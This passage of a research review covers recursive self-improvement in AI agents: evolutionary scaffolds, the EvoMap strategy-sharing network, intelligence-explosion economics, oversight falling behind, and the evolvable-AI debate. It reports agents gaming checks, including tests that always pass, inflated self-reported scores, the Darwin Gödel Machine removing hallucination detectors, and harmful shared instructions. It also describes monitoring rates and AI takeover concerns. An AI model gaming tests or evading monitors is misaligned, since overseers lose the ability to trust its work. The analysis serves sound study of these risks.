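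The benchmark results are better evidence. Evolving the scaffold around Qwen3.6, a frozen open model with 35 billion weights, raised its score on the full Polyglot set from 50.8% to 93.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the evolved scaffold. Liu and colleagues point out that the evolved Qwen3.6 agent beat GPT-5, which is about 117 times as large according to an outside estimate they cite. But they took GPT-5's score from a public leaderboard, so the comparison is between scaffolds as well as models. Before any evolution, the agent using Qwen3.6, a 2026 model, was already 20 points ahead of the best agent the DGM had produced with o3-mini, and that lead came from the companies that train the models.

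In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a method that consults the whole population before each edit, whereas the earlier Group-Evolving Agents shares experience only among a few selected parents. They had noticed that in one run of the earlier method, of the 60 search tasks, nine had been solved by other agents but not by the best one. They concluded that the population had abilities that its leading members lacked.

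Some of that gap must be luck. If each agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving a hard task, the chance that at least one of 17 agents solves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83%, even though none of them solves it reliably. Still, the population's records proved useful. Of its 17 attempts at one SWE-bench task, six succeeded, ten didn't change the code, and one changed only the tests. The records also showed that earlier edits allowing more retries hadn't consistently helped. A language model summarised this for the parent agent, which then found that it could finish without checking whether it had changed anything, and its child added the check.

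Yan and colleagues compared the two methods with the same models, starting agent and schedule, over ten generations of two children each.

| Measure | Group-Evolving Agents | The View from Nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Polyglot, 225 exercises | 90.8% | 96.7% |

The new method also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot. Each method had only two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, but on both benchmarks every run of the new method had a higher best search score than any run of the old one. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance on both benchmarks about once in 120 times. The new method also scored higher on tasks not used in the search. For premise 2, these results suggest that a population gains from pooling its evidence, including evidence from agents too weak to become parents.

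These systems score in the nineties on Polyglot, so the benchmark has little room left to show improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from July 2026, lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary. If a system can change its own evaluator, a rising score may only mean that the new evaluator scores more loosely. To guard against this, the Red Queen system checks each new evaluator against fixed reference answers, according to Chen and colleagues. People still have to supply reference answers they trust.

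### Does improvement speed up?

If gains compounded, later rounds of a run should achieve more than earlier ones. The published curves don't show this clearly. In the DGM experiments, the version with a fixed editor improved early and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. Self-modification seems to have postponed the plateau. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have made further progress.

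A curve of the best score so far can rise even when nothing has improved. Chen and colleagues show that if 80 children are all exactly as good as their ancestor, noise in the test scores will still produce about four new records on average, which become less frequent as the run goes on. The curve must also flatten as it nears 100%, even if the improver keeps getting better.

The score curve can bend upwards even if the improver gets no better. In Liu and colleagues' model, a scaffold with 20 faulty features out of 100 solves 0.8⁵, or 33%, of tasks that need five features each. Repairing ten of the faults raises this by 26 points to 59%, and repairing the other ten raises it by 41 points to 100%. The second gain is larger because a task fails if any of its five features is faulty.

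The improver and the agent it works on change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Chen and colleagues call for a swap test, which gives an early improver and a later one the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares what they produce. Repeating the test over many rounds would show whether the advantage of newer improvers grows. The DGM's comparison with a fixed editor is a different test, because the two runs soon had different agents to work on.

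Few researchers have run a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from identical starts with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, but only four ran this test. The later improver won in three, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised it by 7.2. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently, so it is often hard to tell whether a gain would happen again.

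Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They accept that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but find no proof yet of "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". That fits the evidence from the DGM and its successors. MetaRSI and *Hyperagents* suggest that an improver can improve, which is the first step towards compounding. The next step would be a series of such gains that don't shrink. Two of the studies in Chen and colleagues' census tested improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting system. Both found that later improvers did better, but neither states that the budgets were equal.

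## EvoMap and shared experience: agents that pass on what they learn

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, lineages never exchange discoveries, so a useful tool that evolves in one lineage stays there unless another reinvents it. Under Premise 2, agents should improve faster if they can pass such discoveries on. A fair test must give connected and isolated agents the same resources, because connected agents usually have more computing power as well as more contact.

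### Two parents, shared records

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their system picks two parents from the archive in each round. For each parent, it gathers the past code changes and one failed task attempt, with its log and test result. Both parents read both sets of records. Each then decides what to improve and edits a copy of its own code, so ideas can pass between lineages.

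The system chooses parents by a score that rewards difference as well as skill:

score = share of tasks solved × √novelty

Novelty is an agent's average distance from the four agents most like it. The distance between two agents depends on which tasks each one solves. If each solves six tasks and three are the same, the distance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If they solve the same six, it is zero. An agent that solves 50% of tasks with a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.25, while one that solves 60% with a novelty of 0.09 scores only 0.18.

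For comparison, the team ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which each agent saw only its own records. It ran for twice as many rounds but produced one child per round, so both methods produced the same number of agents. Both also used the same models and switched to a stronger one partway through.

| Measure | Isolated lineages | Groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
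| SWE-bench Verified, fifth-best agent | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Useful tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Cost of the SWE-bench run | about $13,000 | about $13,000 |

The tool count is the best evidence for premise 2 here. The isolated population had also invented the four tools that its best agent lacked, but they stayed in other branches. Isolation had kept the inventions apart without making the population less inventive.

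The size of the advantage is less certain. A score of 71.0% is 355 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 gives 56.7%. That figure is 34 out of 60, which matches the two smaller test sets the team used for screening. The two scores therefore probably come from different sets of tasks, and a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points. The two methods also chose parents by different rules, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. Results from a group of two are also weak evidence of how a thousand agents would do.

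### Four agents and a shared folder

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups on a different kind of problem, in which several agents try to improve the same program at once. Each agent works on its own copy, but all of them can read and add to a shared folder of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. The software reminds them to write a note after every attempt, organise the notes after every ten, and try something different after five attempts without progress.

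The most striking result came from a programming exercise published by Anthropic, in which the aim is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The program initially takes 147,734 cycles, and the best known result was 1,363. One agent reached 1,350 cycles in 56 attempts, and four agents reached 1,103 in 596 attempts. This comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of making more attempts.

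Qu and colleagues therefore also compared four connected agents with the best of four agents working alone. The connected agents won on all three problems tested. This is better evidence, though the budgets may still not have been quite equal. The runs on the hardest problems lasted until progress stopped, so a group that kept finding improvements could have made more attempts.

In 36% of the 596 attempts, an agent started from another agent's code, and 17% of those attempts set a new record. The overall rate was 9%, so attempts that built on an agent's own code must have succeeded only about 5% of the time. Some of this difference is expected even if contact has no special benefit, because agents tend to borrow the leading program, and a small improvement to it sets a new record.

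Part of the benefit comes from memory, which a lone agent can also have. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and tools, its result on the Anthropic exercise worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601.

### How EvoMap works

These experiments connected two to four agents under one team's control, whereas EvoMap is a public network that anyone's agent can join. The company behind it released the client software on February 1, 2026, and EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026) describes how the client works. It reads an agent's logs, picks a suitable strategy and writes a prompt for the agent to follow. The client also works offline, so an agent can accumulate its own strategies without joining the network.

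The network's Genome Evolution Protocol defines two main kinds of asset. A gene is a short strategy for a class of problems, and a capsule is a specific fix made by following a gene. For example, a gene for timeout errors might direct the agent to a certain kind of function call, forbid it to touch the project's version history, and require the project's tests to pass. The capsule would contain the change to the code, with the error message as its search key. Neither changes the weights of the model, which reads the gene as text.

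An asset passes through these stages:

1. An agent with a problem looks for a matching asset in its own store, then on EvoMap's central server, the Hub.
2. If it finds none, it writes a solution and runs the checks that the gene specifies. If they fail, it undoes the change.
3. If the owner has turned on sharing, the agent publishes the gene and the capsule with a record of the change, called an EvolutionEvent.
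4. The Hub rejects near-copies of existing assets and scores the rest. Assets that score at least 25 are promoted, meaning that other agents can find them.
5. Other agents download the asset, try it and report how it went.
6. An agent that adapts a capsule to a new case can publish its version, with a link to the genes behind it.

EvoMap gives the weights in the score as

score = 0.35 × intrinsic quality + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × votes + 0.15 × freshness

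As designed, this is a fairly complete evolutionary system. Usage and votes make up half of an asset's score, so assets that help other agents should score higher.

### The company's physics result

EvoMap's main claim for its genes is that they raise scores on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. Wang, Ren and Zhang (2026) report in *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* that an agent with evolved genes scored 18.57%, against 9.1% for the Gemini model it ran on. A later version with a newer Gemini model scored 27.14%, against 17.7%. Zhang works at EvoMap, so these are a vendor's figures. The run covered 70 problems, so the two agents got 13 and 19 right, each about six or seven more than the model alone.

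The comparison is between an agent and a bare model, so the agent's tools and extra attempts could account for some of the gain. The company also says the first result came from five successive versions, and improving an agent against the same benchmark tends to inflate its score.

Even if the gains are real, they are not evidence that the network helps. In the second run, the agent selected genes 210 times. It chose genes drawn from research papers 148 times, genes from its own earlier runs 44 times and built-in genes 18 times. The paper mentions none from other agents on EvoMap.

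Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on 45 scientific programming tasks. A relevant gene raised the average score of two Gemini models from 51.0% to 54.0%. All of the gain came from the weaker model, which went from 41.8% to 48.2%, while the stronger one stayed at about 60%.

### What happened to 1.5 million assets

*Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the first large independent study of the network. The team, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), collected data from February 11 to March 30, 2026. The data cover 799,389 genes, 792,481 capsules, 128,054 agents and 92,414 bounties (tasks that users post with a reward).

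Agents had never downloaded 98% of the assets. Those they did download seem to have worked, since agents successfully applied 97% of the capsules they downloaded. The low rate of reuse has several possible causes. For 59% of assets, the team found no group of similar ones, which suggests that many were too specialised for anyone else to need. Some users complained that the Hub was often down. Also, 73% of assets were less than a month old when the team collected the data, so some may have found users later.

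Revision appears to have been rarer still. The data contains only 95 separate EvolutionEvents, or one for every 8,300 capsules, although the protocol calls for one with each published solution. Assets also have fields for their ancestry and number of revisions, but the study gives no totals for these, so it doesn't establish how often agents improved each other's work.

The checks were mostly missing or empty. Ye and colleagues first searched each gene's test commands for ones that always succeed, such as one that only prints "ok". They then ran the remaining commands in an isolated environment without the capsule, where a real test should fail because it has nothing to test.

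| Checks in the gene | Share of genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Only checks that always pass | 18.2% |
| Checks that could fail | 15.8% |

The last figure is an upper limit, because a check that fails without the capsule may still be a poor test of whether the capsule works.

### High scores for fixes that fix nothing

The Hub promoted 75% of assets. Usage and votes hardly affected the scores, because 99% of assets had no votes and almost no usage. Most of the variation in scores came from intrinsic quality, which is the average of six measures. The publishing agent reports five of these itself, including its confidence and the number of lines it changed.

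To test how easily an agent could exploit this, Ye and colleagues published capsules with content from research paper abstracts. They registered new agents, varied only what the agents claimed about the capsules, and repeated each version 30 times.

| Claims about the capsule | Score | Higher than this share of promoted capsules |
|---|---|---|
| All at their best values | 40.2 | 75% |
| All typical of the network | 38.6 | 65% |
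| Best values, except for a large code change | 36.0 | 52% |
| All at their worst values | 23.9 | 2% |

The team emphasises the rise from 38.6 to 40.2, which is small. The more serious problem is that these capsules contained no working fix, yet they outscored about two thirds of the promoted capsules even when their claims were only typical. Reporting a small code change raised the score most, and the Hub can't check the reported size because agents don't have to upload their full version history.

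The Hub's scoring also seems to differ from its published rules. By the documented formula, the best claims should give a new agent an intrinsic score of about 0.91 out of 1, but the Hub gave 0.65. Outsiders evidently can't rely on the documentation to know what the network selects for.

Ye and colleagues found only six promoted capsules with all the claims at their best values, so there is little sign that agents already forge every field. But the rewards encourage mass publication. An agent earns 20 credits when the Hub promotes an asset, and only 2 each time another agent uses one with a typical score of 21 to 40. A tenth of the agents published 82% of the promoted assets. One user described running two AIs to farm credits, one to produce assets and another to review and publish them.

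Bounties may be a better test of usefulness because somebody wants the answer. Only 18% of them had a winner, and the winning assets scored slightly higher than the losing ones, with medians of 38.7 and 35.5. Ye and colleagues take this as a hint that the score tracks real problem-solving ability. But the network uses the score to help choose the winner, so winners would tend to score higher even if the score measured nothing useful.

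### Variation without much selection

EvoMap clearly has variation, at least in quantity. It also has a reliable means of heredity, because agents can copy a gene or capsule exactly, but few assets are ever copied. The filter against near-copies could even block small revisions, unless the Hub makes an exception for them. (Communication alone doesn't provide heredity either: the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in OpenAI's July 2026 test incident shared information within a single generation.)

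EvoMap's weakest part is selection by real usefulness. An asset has to pass a promotion test based mostly on claims before other agents can try it, and they try hardly any of the assets that pass. During the study period, EvoMap functioned more as a large store of rarely used assets than as an evolving population. Its results therefore don't count against sharing itself, which worked in the two small experiments that scored every agent or program with a test the agents did not write for themselves.

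There are ways to bring such tests to EvoMap. *LongWoF-Bench* (2026) built genes only from runs whose solutions a separate verifier had confirmed, and obtained 252 genes this way from a Claude Opus model. The EvoMap client also now makes each connected agent a validator by default, which reruns other agents' checks and reports the results. This should catch false claims that a check passed, but it won't catch a check that always passes, because that will pass for the validator too.

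### When everyone copies the leader

Better selection could also reduce variety in the network, as too much migration does in the island model, because every agent has more reason to copy the best strategy when the network identifies it more reliably.

Suppose four agents try four different approaches, each with an independent 30% chance of leading to the best solution. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four switch to whichever approach is ahead on the first day, and an early lead doesn't predict the final result, the chance falls to 30%. Copying makes more sense when early results are reliable, because four agents can develop one approach faster than one agent can.

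The agents in Qu and colleagues' experiment were fairly alike. On the Anthropic exercise, the average overlap between two agents' strategies was 0.43, measured as the number of keywords they shared divided by the number that either used. Two agents that each use 100 keywords and share 60 would have this overlap (60/140), so the paper's interpretation that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique can't be right for a typical pair. All four agents also finished at the same 1,103 cycles. Sharing experience may not have caused these similarities, because all four agents started out identical.

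On EvoMap, agents mostly used assets that had arrived early. Among assets with similar purposes, nearly 93% of those that agents had downloaded were older than 90% of the others in their group. Longer availability may explain part of this, but agents also tended to keep choosing an asset once they had begun to use it. Downloaded assets in these groups averaged about 650 uses each. Because agents tended to stay with what they already used, a better asset that arrived later might never be tried.

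All three systems include measures meant to limit this. Weng's novelty score makes it hard for an agent to become a parent if several others solve the same tasks, and Qu's reminders push agents away from ideas that have stopped working. EvoMap shows agents which topics are crowded, but they can ignore this advice. It also forms temporary groups of agents, using the same formula as Weng's team, and lets the members pool their experience for 48 hours. This is a little like migration between islands, but Ye and colleagues didn't measure whether it preserves variety.

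### The spread of bad strategies

A connection that passes on good strategies also passes on bad ones. Wang and colleagues measured the harm by giving models faulty genes on the 45 programming tasks. A gene that recommended the wrong algorithm lowered the average score to 48.8%, from 51.0% with no gene. A gene from the wrong field had a similar effect.

Good genes could also interfere with each other. Combining two genes meant to be complementary reduced the average to 44.9%, the worst result in that comparison. An agent that collects every useful strategy on a network could therefore do worse than one that picks a single relevant strategy, which limits how far gains can add up through sharing.

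Sharing can also spread repairs. When Weng and colleagues planted a bug in one agent and paired it with a healthy one, the group fixed the bug in 1.4 rounds on average, while an isolated agent needed five. This worked because the damaged agent had a healthy partner to learn from and a test that exposed the bug. But if every agent has copied the same faulty capsule, no healthy partner is left, and a check that tests nothing won't expose the fault.

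Deliberately harmful strategies are the more serious danger. Ye and colleagues cite an audit of marketplaces where agents download similar instructions. Over 90% of the most popular items failed security checks, so popularity is a poor sign of safety. In another study they cite, seven security scanners agreed on only 0.12% of results, so automatic screening is not yet dependable either.

EvoMap's client has some protections. It can hold outside assets in a separate area until the operator marks them as validated, and it runs a gene's test commands only if they begin with one of three approved program names. One of these is Node, which can run any JavaScript program, so the rule doesn't limit what the program does once it starts. The client also can't control what an agent does after reading a gene, and an agent with access to files and a command line can carry out a harmful instruction directly.

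## Why fast iteration is argued to matter, and what slows it

Speed matters to the proposal because it affects both growth and oversight. If each improvement makes the next one quicker, progress accelerates. But faults pass into later generations before anyone sees them if systems change faster than people can test them. Either argument could be right without the other. For example, systems that improve at a steady or even a falling rate could still change too fast for people to check.

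### If each improvement speeds up the next

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, took up the same problem in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), asking how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

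Researchers often use r for the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Software counts as twice as good here if it gets the same results from half the computing power.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When their software doubles in quality, the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling needs the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

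2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take this long:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Fifth | 96 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

With r at 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Real software can't improve without limit on the same chips, so r would eventually have to fall, ending the acceleration. It could end early if AI improves only some parts of the process, such as the kernel AlphaEvolve improved to cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

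The table also shows that premises 3 and 4 are distinct. Halving the length of every generation would halve every number in the table, but it would not move a process out of the left-hand column. Faster iteration brings early gains sooner without making later gains easier to find.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year while research effort triples, r is 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill found a good chance that r is above 1, but the range of estimates also extends below 1. They consider the data poor because researchers have only rough measures of both effort and results.

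The strongest case for an explosion comes from Forethought, a research organisation. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI can do AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. Both figures are their guesses. Compressing three years of progress into one would be a large change, but far short of the unlimited growth that the simple formula allows.

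### Do chips hold the research back?

Past estimates of r come from a period when companies added researchers and chips together. A software explosion would add AI researchers much faster than chips, so how it unfolds depends on how much extra thinking can replace experiments, which need chips.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each design one experiment a week, and enough chips to run all 100. Replacing them with 10,000 equally good AI researchers produces 10,000 designs a week, but the chips can still run only 100. The extra researchers can help by choosing the best designs or finding ways to make each experiment smaller. The main dispute is over how much that would help.

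Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a public product. They also cite Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who tried to use price changes to measure how well researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments. The results were inconclusive.

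Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster as the software improves. This is a reasonable reply if methods that work in small experiments also work in large models, but often they don't. AI agents at Anthropic tried to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

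Some algorithms may also need large amounts of computing to be useful at all. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose the capability of a company's AI depends on A, the quality of its algorithms, and T, the computing power used in training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real progress is even partly like this, a population of brilliant AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to do with the chips they had.

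More capable AI can earn the money to buy those chips, which creates another feedback loop. This loop depends on sales, factories and power stations, so it is slower than one that involves only software. Local opposition also slows it, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What sets the length of a generation

Evaluation can limit the speed of an evolutionary search in the same way. Suppose a generation takes ten hours, of which the system spends one hour writing a new variant and nine testing it. If a better model could write the variant instantly, the generation would still take nine hours, which allows only about 11% more generations in the same time. Making the tests ten times as fast would instead cut the generation to 1.9 hours.

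Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. It matters a great deal here because each round of selection adds only a few bits of information, so a search usually needs many rounds. Their length depends mainly on what the system has to do before it can score a variant:

- **Training.** A change to a scaffold needs no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours per child, a rate of roughly 2,000 generations a year if each child becomes the next parent. Training a large model from scratch takes months. At three months each, there would be four generations a year.
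- **Long tasks.** An agent meant for year-long projects needs testing on long projects. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude did two to three days of an engineer's work in about two hours, or roughly ten times as fast. At that rate, one test on a project that takes a person 2,000 hours would still last more than a week.
- **Physical experiments.** Chemical reactions, crops and patients respond at their own pace. In Anthropic's example, greater intelligence doesn't reveal what a drug does over decades of use until the decades have passed.

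Breeders can shorten these waits by running separate tests at the same time, or by using a small model or a simulation in place of the real thing. But parallel testing doesn't shorten a single long task, and the substitutes have the same problems as a poor evaluator.

### Is research accelerating yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures in September 2026 to judge whether AI research had begun to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is that three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

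return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research corresponds to r, and they set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and on their scale the third quantity is about 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

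When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham's team concludes from this that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Capabilities can still grow quickly because companies keep adding researchers and chips.

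The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, and they give quite different thresholds if research inputs still triple each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
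| 10-fold (Ho, all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

Other corrections have the opposite effect. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor supplies a third of the research effort and chips the rest, making labor four times as productive multiplies the total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is 3% per point, far below the threshold.

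Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR note (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. That level of confidence seems right, given how easily the answer changes.

The fourfold figure is weak evidence. It is the median estimate from 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The amount of code a typical engineer added per day had risen eightfold since 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because such estimates are hard to get right.

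Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up in its overall progress, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that AI is making progress drastically faster. A fourfold gain for researchers can still mean less than a twofold gain overall, as in the calculation that gives labor a one-third share.

Anthropic now also measures how much of its research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it advances AI. There is also no standard way to compile such an index, and relying on AI to rate AI's work is risky, as Business Today's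 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

The results of AI-led research depend heavily on how much room for improvement is left. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

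METR ran a similar test on code that people had already improved. In a public race to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements have produced a 33-fold speed-up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models started from a recent record with up to $10,000 to spend and made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks only the low apples. It picks many in a fresh orchard but fewer on its next visit, unless it has learned to reach higher.

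Research progress depends partly on choosing what to work on, and the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path and asked models for a better next step. Another model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research even without good judgement, because most progress comes from routine trial and error. That is true up to the limit set by Amdahl's law, which depends on how long people take to make the remaining decisions.

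Spending on AI tools for AI researchers has risen sharply. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows that the company's median researcher used about $50 worth a day in April 2026 and about $600 worth in late August. This may mean the tools have become much more useful. It also means that research inputs are growing faster than before, so unless algorithms improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is falling.

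### When changes outrun review

The oversight argument applies whenever a generation is shorter than the time people take to find a fault, even without acceleration. Suppose people take a week to find a fault. A company that trains a new model every three months can correct the fault before the next model, but a system that produces a new generation every four hours may pass it on to 42 generations in that week.

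Some inherited software faults are easy to repair because people can restore an earlier copy. But restoring the last healthy ancestor loses 42 generations of improvements, and keeping them requires someone to work out which ones depend on the fault. Some faults also raise the score, so selection spreads them instead of leaving their spread to chance. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of the markers that detected made-up results. Anthropic warns that, similarly, the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour that their makers did not intend, could grow more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

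Review is already falling behind in ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's head of technology asked engineers to use AI to double their completed code changes. They reached the target in the tenth month, and by then the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

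| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of code changes | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. Much of the remaining review also became less thorough. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

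The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed about the same, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses outages and faults that take a long time to appear. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so results elsewhere may differ. Because the company makes customer-support software, the study shows how human review falls behind, but not what happens when the unreviewed code shapes the next AI system.

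Anthropic's operations are closer to that case. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two in every 1,000 records, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million this way.

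Such a small share could be enough if the automated filters reliably pick out the worst cases. AI reviewers can catch things that people miss. Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. But a filter can flag only the problems it recognises, and one built on the same model as the agents it monitors may share their blind spots.

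Competition makes the problem worse because testing takes up so much of a generation that a company in a race has most to gain from shortening it, even though testing is how faults are caught. In the ten-hour example, cutting the tests from nine hours to one would make the search five times as fast, while speeding up mutation could make it at most about 11% faster.

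## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

A company that cuts back on testing still decides which of its AI systems to copy. In April 2026, three researchers warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that people could lose that power. They were Viktor Müller, a Hungarian biologist who studies how viruses evolve; Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a Hungarian biologist known for his work on the "major transitions" in evolution, such as the step from single cells to animals and plants. In a statement from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned of a new transition in which AI replaces humans or at least dominates them.

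They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, such systems may soon emerge from current trends. The dispute that followed is mostly about premise 5, especially which traits evolution would favor if people no longer chose what to copy.

### Breeders and ecosystems

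Müller's team distinguishes two kinds of AI evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody does either, and selection favors whatever persists and gets copied.

Both kinds already exist. Developers act as breeders when they vary prompts or whole models and keep the ones that score best on a benchmark. Tierra was an ecosystem, though a sealed one. Müller's team argues that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry, the paper's main critic, quotes the paper at length, including this argument, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

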